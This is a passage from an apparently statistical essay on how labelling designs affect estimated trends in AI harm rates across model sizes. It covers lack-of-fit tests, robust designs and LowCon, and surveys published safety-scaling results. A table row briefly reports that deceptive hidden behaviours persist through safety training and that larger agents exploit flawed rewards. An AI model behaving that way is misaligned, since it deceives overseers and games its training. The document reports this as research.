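So far we have treated the line through the pool as the right answer. One could instead say that the two designs estimate different quantities, each correctly. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) develops this view. It defines the slope as a property of the best-fitting line, whether or not the trend is straight, and proves that the slope depends on the distribution of the covariates if and only if the trend is not straight. The sequel, *Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016), defines a regression quantity as well specified if its value doesn't depend on where in the range of the covariates the responses come from.

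By this definition, the slope of the jump is badly misspecified. Here is what several designs would give with unlimited labels:

| Models labelled | Slope, points per step |
|---|---|
| The smallest and the largest | 2.00 |
| All seven, by leverage sampling, without weights | 1.52 |
| The two smallest and the two largest | 1.38 |
| All seven, equally | 1.29 |
| The six smallest | 0 |

Five teams could use these designs on the same family and report five different slopes, even if all their labels were correct. The team using leverage sampling could bring its slope close to the even design's by weighting each label by the inverse of its selection probability. Li and Meng call this correction essential for estimating the full-data line.

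Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, describe how such differences can mislead. Suppose the same curve relates income to education for men and women, but men and women in an industry have different levels of education. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will find different slopes and may conclude that education pays off differently for men and women. Likewise, a reader who compares the harm trends of two model families could mistake a difference in which model sizes were labelled for a difference in safety training.

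#### How each design weighs the steps

Buja and colleagues also give a way to interpret the slopes in the table. A least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of observations, with each pair weighted by the squared distance between its two covariate values. The extreme-point design uses only the smallest and largest models, so its slope is the total change between them divided by six, which is the unweighted average of the six steps between neighbouring models.

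Adding up the weights of the even design's 21 pairs of models shows that its slope is also an average of the six steps, but with weights of 6, 10, 12, 12, 10 and 6 out of 56. The two middle steps count twice as much as the first and last because more pairs of models span them. A jump of 12 points at the last step therefore gives a slope of 12 × 6/56, or 1.29, while the same jump next to the middle model gives 2.57. The extreme-point design gives 2.00 wherever the jump occurs.

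So the even design isn't neutral, and its line also fits the jump badly. It gives a harm rate of 7.6% for the largest model, barely half the true rate, and a slightly negative rate for the smallest.

Random sampling is no more neutral, because the line it estimates depends on what the team put into the pool. If the largest model had written twice as many outputs as each of the others, the best line through the pool would have a slope of 1.76 instead of 1.29. A team that wants the line to describe the harm users encounter could make each model's share of the pool match its share of real use. Otherwise, the pool's proportions usually depend on how the team happened to generate the outputs.

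Random sampling also adds a small source of error. Even with noise-free labels, the slope would vary between samples, because chance changes how many labels each model gets, and the best-fitting line for a curved trend depends on each model's share of the labels. Buja and colleagues call this a conspiracy of nonlinearity and random covariates. It would add only about 3% to the variance of the slope for the jump, and a team can avoid it by fixing the number of labels per model.

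### A U-shaped trend

Both designs give a slope of zero for the U-shape, because harm falls by 9 points from the smallest model to the middle one and then rises by 9 points to the largest. Buja and colleagues use this kind of curve as their example of a relationship with no single direction, which no straight line can usefully summarize.

The designs differ in what else the team learns. If it labels outputs from only the smallest and largest models, it finds that 14% are harmful for both and fits a flat line. The line overestimates the middle model's true rate of 5% by 9 points. A developer using it to choose which model to release would see no reason to prefer a middle-sized one, although the best of them produces harmful outputs at just over a third of the rate of either model tested.

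The even design also gives a flat line, at 9%, which is wrong for five of the seven models. But the team has measured rates for all seven, so it can add a term for the square of the code. With 100 labels per model, the estimated coefficient would average 1.0, with a standard error of 0.33. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the curve about 85% of the time.

### Two points cannot test a line

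The standard check on a fitted line is a lack-of-fit test, which compares how far the models' measured rates fall from the line with how much the labels vary within each model. The variation within a model can come only from labelling noise. If the rates are farther from the line than that noise would explain, either the trend is not straight or the models scatter around it.

Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* gives $c - 2$ degrees of freedom for lack of fit, where $c$ is the number of distinct covariate values. Degrees of freedom count the independent ways in which the rates can depart from the line, and fitting the line uses up two. A team with seven models has five left, but a team with only two models has none and can't run the test, however many outputs it labels.

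In *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, Box and Draper (1959) distinguish "variance error", which comes from sampling, from "bias error", which comes from fitting a form that can't represent the true relationship. They require a good design to allow a check on the fitted form.

Psychologists have long used the same shortcut, often studying only the people with the highest and lowest scores on a scale. In *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) trace the practice back to Alfred Binet, who in 1900 compared the five most and six least intelligent children in a class of 32. They warn that leaving out the middle can make it impossible to find a curve, "essentially forcing linearity", partly because researchers with only two groups rarely think to look for one. They advise against the method unless researchers have good reason to rule out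 a nonlinear relationship.

#### What a third model adds

Adding one model between the two extremes makes it possible to test for curvature. NIST, the US standards institute, says that quantifying curvature requires at least three levels of a variable. McClelland recommends the middle value for the third level because the curves in his example are farthest apart there. In an even design, the middle model doesn't affect the slope, but it may be the most informative about the trend's shape.

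The best model to check depends on how the team suspects the trend departs from a straight line. The line through the two ends is most wrong at the middle model for the U-shape and at the second-largest model for the jump, where it gives 12% and the true rate is 2%. If the team checked only the middle model in the jump case, it would find a gap of 6 points but couldn't tell the jump from a steady curve.

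With one model of each size, a lack-of-fit test also can't separate a curved trend from ordinary differences between models. The largest model might be at 14% because harm jumps at that size or because something went wrong in training that model. If the models scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of 2 points and each has 100 labels, a test that allows only for labelling noise would reject the line about one time in five, instead of the intended one in twenty. The team would need several models of the same size to tell the two explanations apart.

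Passing the lack-of-fit test is also weak evidence that the trend is straight. Buja and colleagues point out that almost any curve looks straight over a short enough range, so a narrow family may show no lack of fit even if the trend bends sharply outside its range.

### What the extremes measure without assuming a line

A good defence of the extreme-point design is that comparing two models doesn't depend on the shape of the trend. With 350 labels on each end model, the estimated difference between them is unbiased and has a standard error of 2.0 points for both the jump and the straight line.

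The even design is worse at estimating the difference between the two end models. A team can multiply the fitted slope by six, but for the jump this gives 7.7 points instead of 12. Comparing the end models directly avoids that bias but uses only 200 of the 700 labels, which raises the standard error to 3.7 points. Matching the extreme-point design's precision would take 2,450 labels, or 3.5 times as many. The extreme-point design therefore has a larger advantage in estimating this difference, which doesn't require fitting a line, than in estimating the slope of a straight line, where the ratio was only 2.25.

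This defence applies to the difference between the largest and smallest models, but not to every conclusion a team might draw from it. In the jump example, the largest model is 12 points more harmful than the smallest, but harm rises by 2 points per doubling only on average, since five of the six steps are flat. In the U-shaped example, the largest model is no more harmful than the smallest, but a team would be wrong to conclude that harm doesn't vary with scale.

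Preacher and colleagues accept that extreme groups save observations, but they add two cautions that apply even when the trend is straight.

An extreme-point design gains precision from the choice of where to collect labels, not from discarding labels already collected. If a team has 100 labels on each of the seven models and throws away those on the middle five, the variance of its estimated slope rises by 56%.

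Labeling only the extreme groups also inflates correlations. In the original running example, the correlation between model code and harm is 0.22 if the labels come from the two ends and 0.15 if they come evenly from all seven models, although the slope is 2 in both cases. A team that reports the correlation from the ends as if it described the whole family would exaggerate how closely harm follows scale. Preacher and colleagues recommend reporting the raw slope instead.

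### A jump beyond the largest model

Labelling outputs from the middle models can reveal a jump within the range of sizes that the team has tested, but no design can reveal a jump outside that range. The probability of any set of labels depends only on the harm rates of the models that wrote the outputs. If two trends agree for all seven tested models and differ for the eighth, any set of labels on the seven models' outputs has the same probability under both trends. The team therefore can't tell the two trends apart, whichever of those outputs it labels.

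Suppose the jump occurs at the largest model, which the developer has not yet trained. The developer has six smaller models, all with harm rates of 2%, and spreads 700 labels evenly over them. The fitted line is flat apart from noise, and a lack-of-fit test finds no problem because the harm rate is constant across those six models. The forecast for the next model is 2%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Once trained, that model has a harm rate of 14%, ten standard errors above the forecast.

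An extreme-point design on the same six models would reduce the standard error of the forecast to 0.9 points, and the best design for forecasting would reduce it to 0.7. Either design would make the team more confident in the same wrong forecast, because the standard error measures only the noise in the labels, not the chance that the trend changes shape past the last model. To judge that chance, the team needs other evidence, such as how other model families behaved at larger sizes, or it must wait and label the new model's outputs.

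## Do measured safety trends follow a straight line in model scale?

Some safety trends follow a straight line over the model sizes tested, and others bend or change direction. Most studies have too few models to tell a straight line from a curve. The evidence also covers outcomes other than harm rates, such as the effort needed to correct a model, and their trends can have a different shape.

### Which way the trends go

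Canale collected published results on safety and model size and sorted them by risk. These are the main ones, with sizes in billions of parameters (B):

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models | Flat or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safety training) | Fewer examples needed in "many-shot" attacks | Harder to attack after training on human feedback | No link with size within families, 7B to 70B |
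| Poisoned training data | More susceptible, 1.5B to 72B | – | – |
| Sycophancy | More agreement with the user | Less guessing from the wording of questions about images | Common across assistants |
| Truthfulness | Largest pretrained models least truthful | Stated confidence closer to actual accuracy | Accuracy rises, honesty does not |
| Deception | Hidden behaviours survive safety training longest | Less deception escapes a lie detector, 1B to 405B | – |
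| Gaming the reward used in training | More capable agents exploit flawed rewards more | 6.9B model does it less than 1B model | Weak link with size (two sizes) |

Different harms can trend in opposite directions between the same two models. From the 7B to the 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images, one form of sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3%, while guessing from the wording fell from 27.5% to 4.7%. A team therefore can't assume that one harm's trend will have the same shape as another's.

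### Early trends that changed with the training or the range

Training can matter as much as size. In Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), people made 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful outputs and rated how well their attempts had worked. The models had 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four types. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The trend was flat for plain language models, for models that were only prompted to behave well, and for models that generated several answers and kept the least harmful. Three sizes were enough to show these directions, but too few to show much about whether the trends follow a straight line.

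*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* gives a recent example of the same dependence. It compares two ways of training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Under standard preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts rose sharply with size. Under a staged version of that training, it stayed between 2% and 8%. The gap between the methods grew from 1.6 percentage points at the smallest size to 13 at the middle size and 29 at the largest. With one training run per size, the exact shape of this growth is uncertain, but the two trends differ greatly in direction.

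A trend can also reverse as models improve. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Canale later tested Qwen2.5 models on questions from the same set, and the share of false answers fell from 53% at 0.5 billion parameters to 12% at 72 billion. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Canale's models chose between two answers instead of writing their own. The questions had also been public for years, and he didn't check whether the models had seen them in training.

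The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, presents 11 such datasets. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested even larger models and found that on six of the contest's eleven tasks, performance fell with scale and then rose again. One of McKenzie's proposed causes could explain this U shape. If a task contains an easier task as a distraction, a medium-sized model may be capable enough to solve only the easier task, while a larger model can solve the intended one. Adding a single worked example to the prompt made every inverse trend flat or U-shaped, so the shape also depended on the prompt.

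Later work still finds inverse scaling in some places. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark, 115 problems in all, and finds it within the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. These problems have right and wrong answers, so they aren't evidence about harm. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) studies a different kind of scale, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. *SafeRBench* (2025) is closer to safety trends, and reports that safety first improves with model size and then declines because the largest models become too readily helpful.

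### Harm rates within one family

Three studies from 2026 report harm rates at three or four sizes of the same model family. The last column of the table gives a p-value for the straight line, which is the probability of a departure from the line at least as large as the measured one if the line were correct and the only noise came from sampling the outputs.

| Family and study | Sizes, billions of parameters | Harm rates, % | p-value for a straight line |
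|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, *SSP-Bench* | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 6.2, 8.6, 15.6, 14.5 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5, Pal | 0.5, 7, 72 | 11.8, 8.8, 1.8 | 0.16 |
| Llama, Pal | 1, 3, 70 | 16.0, 10.6, 3.4 | 0.30 |
| InternVL2.5, Shi and colleagues | 8, 38, 78 | 40.1, 28.6, 31.5 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3VL, Shi and colleagues | 8, 32, 235 | 19.8, 17.5, 15.3 | 0.52 |

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave each model 400 plainly worded harmful requests. An automated judge labelled the answers, and one person rechecked a tenth of them. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used 3,801 image-text pairs and an automated judge. *SSP-Bench* also used an automated judge, and two people checked 200 items. None of these trends relies mainly on human labels, and none of the three studies tests whether its trend is curved. Pal draws straight lines through the points, while the other two compare the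 rates directly.

Sampling noise is too small to explain how far the Gemma-3 and InternVL2.5 rates fall from a line. But both studies have only one model of each size. If models scattered around the line with a standard deviation of about 1 point for Gemma-3 or a little over 2 points for InternVL2.5, which is plausible, neither departure would be significant at the 5% level. Many of Shi and colleagues' prompts are also variants of one another, so their p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

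The usual test for curvature adds a squared term to the regression, but it would miss the pattern in Gemma-3. The four rates alternate above and below the line, so a quadratic curve fits hardly better than a straight line, and the estimated squared term is about half a standard error from zero. A more general lack-of-fit test does detect the departure from a straight line.

The measured trend also depends on the prompts. From the smallest Gemma-3 model to the largest, the safety score fell by 8.3 points on *SSP-Bench*'s newly generated prompts but by only 1.1 points on an older, fixed set of tests, because nearly every model scored above 90% on those tests. A team using the older tests could easily have concluded that the trend was flat.

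For Qwen3VL, Shi and colleagues describe diminishing returns from scale. The harm rate fell by 1.2 points per doubling up to 32 billion parameters and by 0.8 points per doubling after that. The difference is smaller than its standard error, so a straight line fits these figures just as well. For InternVL2.5, they attribute the rise in harm rate from 28.6% to 31.5% to new capabilities outpacing the safety training. The rise is probably real for the two models compared, but one pair of models can't establish its cause.

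Studies with more models usually mix model families. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) fits straight lines in log size to results from 18 open models that plan tasks for robots. The share of safe plans rose 0.45 times as fast as the share of workable plans, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.55. The paper explains the safety rate as roughly how often a model plans successfully multiplied by how often it intends to be safe. If both rates rose in a straight line, their product would be a curve. In these models, the rate of intending to be safe barely changed with size, so the safety rate stayed roughly proportional to planning success.

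Al-Kaswan and colleagues summarize their trend with a correlation coefficient, which is even less informative about shape. It measures how closely the points follow a line, but not where they deviate from it.

*The Granularity Gap* has thousands of scored responses, but with only two model classes in each generation of Gemini, it cannot show a curve.

### Why a harm rate cannot stay on a line

A harm rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so no sloping line can continue forever, and existing models are already close enough to those limits for this to matter. In Canale's tests of Qwen2.5 before any corrective training, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% at 0.5 billion parameters to 96% at 72 billion. That is 4.9 percentage points per doubling in size, and one more doubling at the same pace would take the share past 100%. The best-fit line through Pal's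 three Qwen2.5 rates reaches zero at about 270 billion parameters, and developers have released models more than twice that size.

Fitting a straight line to the log-odds of harm, as logistic regression does, keeps predicted rates between 0 and 1. Fitting the line to the logarithm of the rate prevents negative rates but allows rates above 1, so it works best when harm is rare. If the logarithm of the rate is linear in the logarithm of model size, the rate follows a power law, and each doubling of model size multiplies it by the same factor.

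Besides testing plain requests, Pal put harmful requests inside published jailbreak templates, which raised the log-odds of harm by between 1.7 and 2.9 for each of twelve models. In percentage points, the increase ranged from 7.6 to 59.0 and looked far greater for weak models than for strong ones, but much of that difference came from the models' different harm rates on the plain requests.

Converting harm rates to log-odds doesn't straighten every trend, and it can make a trend look more curved. For Qwen2.5 on plain requests, the harm rate fell by 0.8 points per doubling between the two smaller models and 2.1 points per doubling between the two larger ones, a difference that sampling noise could explain. In log-odds, the second decline is almost six times as steep as the first, and the p-value for a straight line drops from 0.16 to about 0.01.

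At least two things besides model size could explain that bend. Pal ran compressed versions of the two smaller models himself but used a hosting service for the largest, so the bend comes exactly where the set-up changed. The judge's errors could also explain it. The largest model's rate of 1.8% is about seven harmful outputs in 400, and Pal calculates that all of them might actually be harmless if the judge wrongly flagged slightly more than 1.8% of harmless answers. A logarithmic scale magnifies such errors when the rate is low.

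Such rescaling also cannot straighten a trend that changes direction. InternVL2.5's harm rate falls and then rises whether it is expressed in percentage points, log-odds or logarithms.

### A simple law for safety probes

The most regular relationship with model size in recent safety research is for a different outcome, the error of safety probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful content. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels. They measured a probe's error as one minus the probability that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

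With a million labels, the error for the seven Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. A power law fits these seven points well:

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, and each doubling lowers the error by about 14%. With fewer labels the error is higher, and Wu and Wei describe the whole pattern by

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

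where $D$ is the number of labels and $B$ is 3,400 for Qwen2.5. The error starts at 0.5 with no labels and falls towards a floor, $E(N)$, as labels accumulate. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 0.36 with 700 labels and 0.10 with a million. The floor is a limit on what more labels can do at a given size. It falls as the model grows.

The power law held in all five families, but its steepness varied a lot. Each doubling multiplied the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3. A team would have to fit the law again for each family.

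Wu and Wei report an R² of 0.94 for the Qwen2.5 fit, so the power law accounts for 94% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. This is weaker evidence for the shape than it sounds, because a straight line through the raw errors would have an R² of 0.97 even if seven points at the same sizes lay exactly on that power law. The difference still matters, because under the power law the first doubling of model size reduces the error about two and a half times as much as the last.

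Predicting the error of a larger model is a harder test. When fitted to a family's smaller models, the laws predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. But at the top of the Qwen2.5 range, the power law predicts a change in error of only about 0.01 from one size to the next, so a prediction can be within 0.02 and still get the trend wrong.

Even a perfect law relating probe error to model scale would not determine the shape of a safety trend. Probe error measures how easily a classifier can recognize harm from a model's activations, and a model with low probe error may still often produce harmful outputs.

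### The effort needed to correct a model

Canale is among the few who planned a test for curvature in advance. He measured the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target and fitted it as a power of model size. An exponent of 1 means that effort grows in proportion to size, and a smaller exponent means that it grows more slowly. He registered his analyses before seeing the outcomes, which makes it harder to choose a convenient curve afterwards.

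In the main pilot, he trained a small add-on to each of the seven Qwen2.5 base models, using the same recipe at every size. He counted the training examples needed to reduce false answers to 10%, risky statements about matters such as power and survival to 5%, or agreement with the user's view to 55%. Most conditions had three training runs per size, except at 72 billion parameters, where there was one. He multiplied the number of examples by model size to convert it into computing effort, since larger models need more computation per example.

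The average exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky statements. Both curves steepened with size, with p-values for the squared term of 0.02 for false answers and 0.003 for risky statements. Only the second remained significant after adjustment for the pilot's five analyses. In the curved fits, the local exponent at 72 billion parameters was 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for risky statements, with wide intervals. At the top of the size range, correction may therefore no longer get relatively easier as models grow, although the average exponents suggest that it does.

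For sycophancy, an apparent jump in effort at large scale came from chance variation in one training run. Between 32 and 72 billion parameters, the effort appeared to rise with a local exponent of 4.1, which could easily be mistaken for a sudden change. Canale then trained the largest model twice more, and both new runs reached the target about as quickly as the runs at 14 and 32 billion. With all three runs included, the squared term had a p-value of 0.83.

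The second study reanalyses public data on Pythia models that other researchers trained to resist attacks on a spam filter. The data cover eight model sizes, from about 8 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs at each size. The compute needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% grew with model size at an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The estimated curve again steepened with size, but the squared term was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.06). The number of training rounds also fell from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest, which could have changed the trend's slope or curvature.

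Effort and harm can change quite differently with model size. Before correction, larger Qwen2.5 models were much more sycophantic and gave fewer false answers, while their rate of risky statements stayed between 37% and 48%. Yet the effort exponent for sycophancy was below 1, although too uncertain for Canale to classify. A curved effort trend therefore doesn't imply a curved harm trend. Canale tested effort for curvature, so the seven harm rates he measured for each risk remain largely unused as evidence of the harm trend's shape.

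### Could the existing data reveal a curve?

Suppose the running example followed the gentle curve from 2% to 14%, which is at most 2.6 percentage points below the straight line. With 100 labels per model, a test for a squared term would detect this curve only 18% of the time. A team would need about 5,000 labels in total to detect it 80% of the time. With three models and 400 labels each, the size of Pal's tests within a family, the test would detect it 43% of the time.

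Those figures assume that models of the same size have identical harm rates. If those rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the three-model study would detect the curve about 15% of the time, even if the team knew how large the variation was. A study of seven models with unlimited labels would detect it only about a quarter of the time. A strong U-shape is much easier to detect, which may be one reason reports of non-linear trends tend to feature reversals.

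Research on scaling laws in general, which mostly concerns training loss, has more data but similar weaknesses. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers, of which 45 gave a formula for the trend but only 28 described how they had fitted it. The papers that stated their number of data points used between four and several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Li and colleagues also show that seemingly small choices in fitting can change the resulting law.

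Most comparisons of safety across model sizes include two to five sizes, which is near the bottom of that range. None of the five harm trends in the table above includes enough models to detect a gentle curve reliably, so the three that look consistent with a straight line are weak evidence that safety trends are straight.

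## Which designs guard against a wrong model?

An even design can reveal that a trend isn't straight, which an extreme-point design can't do, but the even design estimates the slope less precisely. Several designs lie between the two, and a team can also correct for an uneven design when fitting the line. Both approaches need some labels from the middle models.

### Averaging the error over the whole range

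Box and Draper judged a design by how far the fitted line is likely to be from the truth, averaged over the whole region of interest. For the seven models in the running example, this integrated mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{7}\sum_j E\left[(\hat{h}_j - h_j)^2\right] = V + B$$

Here $h_j$ is the true harm rate of model $j$ and $\hat{h}_j$ is its rate on the fitted line. $V$ is the average variance of the fitted rates, and $B$ is their average squared bias.

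Box and Draper worked through the case where an experimenter fits a straight line but the true relationship is quadratic. Suppose the trend in the running example is a line plus $\phi x^2$, and the design is symmetric around the middle model. If $m$ is the mean squared code of the labelled outputs, then

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{4}{m}\right), \qquad B = \phi^2\left[(m-4)^2 + 12\right]$$

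Moving labels outward raises $m$ and lowers $V$, but it also pulls the fitted line towards the ends of the curve and away from its middle. $B$ is smallest when $m$ is 4, the mean squared code of the seven models, so the even design has the least bias. The 12 remains under every design because a straight line cannot fit a curve exactly. Switching from the even design to the extreme-point design lowers $V$ by 28% and triples $B$.

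For the gentle curve, $\phi$ is about 0.28 percentage points. With 700 labels and constant noise, the best $m$ is about 5, much closer to the even design's 4 than to the extreme-point design's 9, although $V$ is still nearly twice $B$. Box and Draper found the same pattern on a continuous range from −1 to 1. They measured spread by the root mean square distance of the points from the centre, which is 1 when every point is at an end. The best spread is 0.58 if only bias matters, 0.62 if bias and variance contribute equally, and only 0.72 if variance contributes four times as much as bias. They suggested that an experimenter who has to ignore either bias or variance might do better to ignore variance.

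A design can have low bias against a quadratic without labels on every model. A team with 350 labels on each of the models coded −2 and 2 would also have an $m$ of 4, but it couldn't test whether a straight line fits, and it would have no such protection against other shapes. Box and Draper prove that if the truth is a polynomial of higher degree, the bias is smallest when the design's moments (the averages of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on) match those of a uniform spread, up to an order that rises with the degree. Someone who knew nothing about the shape would therefore spread the labels evenly. Box and Draper thought such complete ignorance was unrealistic, since most relationships are fairly smooth.

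Their argument is about fitted harm rates. It is weaker for a team that wants only the slope, because under a symmetric design an $x^2$ term moves the line up or down but doesn't tilt it.

### Designing for the worst departure

In 1975 Peter Huber dropped the assumption that the departure from the line is quadratic and limited only its size. Wiens (2015), in *Robustness of Design*, reviews the work that followed. For the seven models, Huber's class contains every departure $f$ that meets two conditions:

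$$\sum_j f_j = \sum_j x_j f_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j f_j^2 \le \frac{\eta^2}{n}$$

The first condition says that $f$ has no straight-line part, which would belong to the line. The second limits its total size. The limit shrinks as $n$ grows so that neither noise nor bias dominates automatically in large samples. For each design, one finds the departure in the class that does the most damage, then chooses the design for which that damage is smallest. The quantity to minimize is

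$$(1-\nu)\times\text{variance} + \nu\times\text{largest squared bias}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\eta^2}{\sigma^2+\eta^2}$$

On a continuous range from −1 to 1, Huber's solution spreads the labels with a bowl-shaped density, proportional to $x^2 - a$ where that is positive and zero elsewhere. Wiens (2023), in *Jittering and Clustering*, gives the value of $a$ for each $\nu$. A $\nu$ close to 0 means the team trusts the line, and half the labels go to each end. At about 0.24, the density is proportional to $x^2$ and falls to zero at the centre. At 0.5, it is about four times as high at the ends as in the middle, and as $\nu$ approaches 1 it becomes flat.

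On a continuous range, every real design has infinite worst-case error under Huber's class of departures. A real design has finitely many points, and the class includes departures with narrow spikes at exactly those points, which add almost nothing to the departure's total size but can ruin the fit. Wiens avoids this by drawing each point at random from a small interval around its intended position, so a departure can't be matched to the points in advance. In a test with ten observations, drawing one from each interval brought the error close to the theoretical minimum of 2.31, while ten independent draws from Huber's density gave an average error of 2.72. The problem doesn't arise for model scale, because the seven models are the whole range and there are no points between them.

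*Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (Wiens, 2025) gives formulas for a finite set of points like this one. For the designs considered here, the variance term is $7 + 28/m$ and the largest squared bias is $7\sum w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the share of labels on model $j$. The bias term grows as labels become more concentrated, because a departure adds the most bias where the labels are. It is 3.5 for the extreme-point design and 1 for the even design, which is the lowest possible value.

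Few teams could say what $\nu$ should be, but Wiens proves that they don't have to, because the same family of designs solves two easier problems. A team can limit the variance and minimize the worst-case bias, or limit the bias and minimize the variance. Heo, Schmuland and Wiens (2001), in *Restricted minimax robust designs for misspecified regression models*, describe the choice as an insurance premium, meaning the efficiency that an experimenter will give up for protection against a wrong model.

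If the team wants to choose $\nu$, it can start from a curve it considers plausible. With 700 labels, a departure as large as the gentle curve's gives a $\nu$ of 0.87. The minimax design then puts 142 labels on each end model, 100 on each model one step in, 75 on each model two steps in and 66 on the middle one. This is close to an even split, as Box and Draper would have predicted.

Planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic, because the worst departure from the assumed model may be a shape no real trend would follow. ELOS, the selection method of Kong and colleagues, averages over possible departures instead. How one limits the departure also matters. Some statisticians limit it separately at each point, but Wiens objects that the resulting designs usually put all their observations at a few extreme points and so provide no data on what happens in between.

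### LowCon: spreading labels over several covariates

Meng and colleagues designed LowCon for selecting outputs from a fixed pool with several covariates. They show that the squared error of the coefficients is at most

$$\sigma^2\,\text{tr}\left[(X^\top X)^{-1}\right] + \alpha^2\,\frac{\text{tr}(X^\top X)}{\lambda_{\min}(X^\top X)}$$

where $X$ holds the covariates of the labelled outputs and $\alpha$ limits the departure relative to the distance from the origin. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures the information in the direction that the labels cover worst. If it is close to zero, the bound is enormous. The fraction is smallest when the labels are equally informative in every direction, which means that the condition number (the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest) is 1. LowCon is short for "low condition number pursuit", and its steps are:

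1. Rescale every covariate to run from −1 to 1.
2. Trim the range of each covariate, by default to the values between its 1st and 99th percentiles.
3. Generate as many target points as there are labels, using an orthogonal Latin hypercube. A Latin hypercube cuts each covariate's range into equal slices, one per label, and puts exactly one target in each slice. The orthogonal kind also keeps the correlations between covariates low, and its condition number is rarely above 1.13.
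4. For each target, find the nearest output in the pool and label it.
5. Fit the regression by ordinary least squares.

The design trims each end because pools are sparse at their edges, so a target near a corner may have no output close to it. In simulations with ten covariates, Meng and colleagues found that trimming 10% from each end did badly in many cases, and that trimming nothing did worse than trimming 1% when the model was wrong. They recommend trimming between 0.5% and 5%.

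The bound doesn't fully explain why LowCon works. Labels divided equally among the corners of the range also have a condition number of 1 and give a smaller variance, so by this bound the corners are the better choice. LowCon's protection must come mainly from covering the interior, and the evidence for that is experimental.

Meng and colleagues simulated pools of 10,000 rows with 10 or 20 covariates, under four kinds of departure from the linear model and one case with no departure. LowCon consistently beat random sampling. IBOSS did well when the linear model was correct but was erratic when it wasn't, and sometimes did worse than random sampling. They also used two real datasets, predicting the sand content of 1,157 African soil samples from five covariates and the prices of about 54,000 diamonds from three. The table shows the average squared distance between the coefficients estimated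 from the selected rows and those estimated from the full data.

| Data | Labels | Random | Leverage sampling | IBOSS | LowCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | 25 | 5.39 | 2.92 | 34.87 | 1.18 |
| Soil | 100 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 2.84 | 0.27 |
| Diamonds | 15 | 7.01 | 4.24 | 8.96 | 3.40 |
| Diamonds | 60 | 1.36 | 0.83 | 8.16 | 0.80 |

On the diamonds data, quadrupling the number of labels cut random sampling's error by 81% but IBOSS's by only 9%, as one would expect if most of the IBOSS error is bias. LowCon's lead over leverage sampling had almost disappeared at the larger sample size. These samples are very small, and a safety team with 700 labels and a few covariates would be well beyond the sizes at which LowCon's advantage was largest.

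LowCon can also be biased. On the line-plus-wave data from earlier, its squared error was 0.028 with 10 labels and still 0.028 with 50. Random sampling's error fell from 0.148 to 0.105.

This design would be a poor choice if scale were the only covariate. The targets would be evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and each end model would be the nearest match for half as many targets as each of the other five models. The end models would get about 58 labels each and the others about 117, so the slope estimate would be less precise than under the even design.

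### Correcting the fit with weights

A team can also sample unevenly and correct for it afterwards. Suppose output $i$ has a known chance $\pi_i$ of selection, and every output in the pool has some chance. The team gives each label a weight of $1/\pi_i$ and computes

$$\hat{\beta}_W = (X_S^\top W X_S)^{-1} X_S^\top W y_S, \qquad W = \text{diag}(1/\pi_i)$$

for the selected outputs $S$. An output with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts 20 times if the team draws it, and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. The weighted sums in the formula therefore estimate the sums over the whole pool, and with enough labels the line approaches the one that the team would get by labelling everything. Li and Meng give this as the general recipe for random subsampling with unequal probabilities.

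Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, uses this to challenge Box and Draper. He argues that bias dominated their results because they fitted the line by ordinary least squares, which gives a different line for each uneven design when the trend is curved. With weights, the bias becomes negligible compared with the variance as the sample grows, and an even design is no longer the best.

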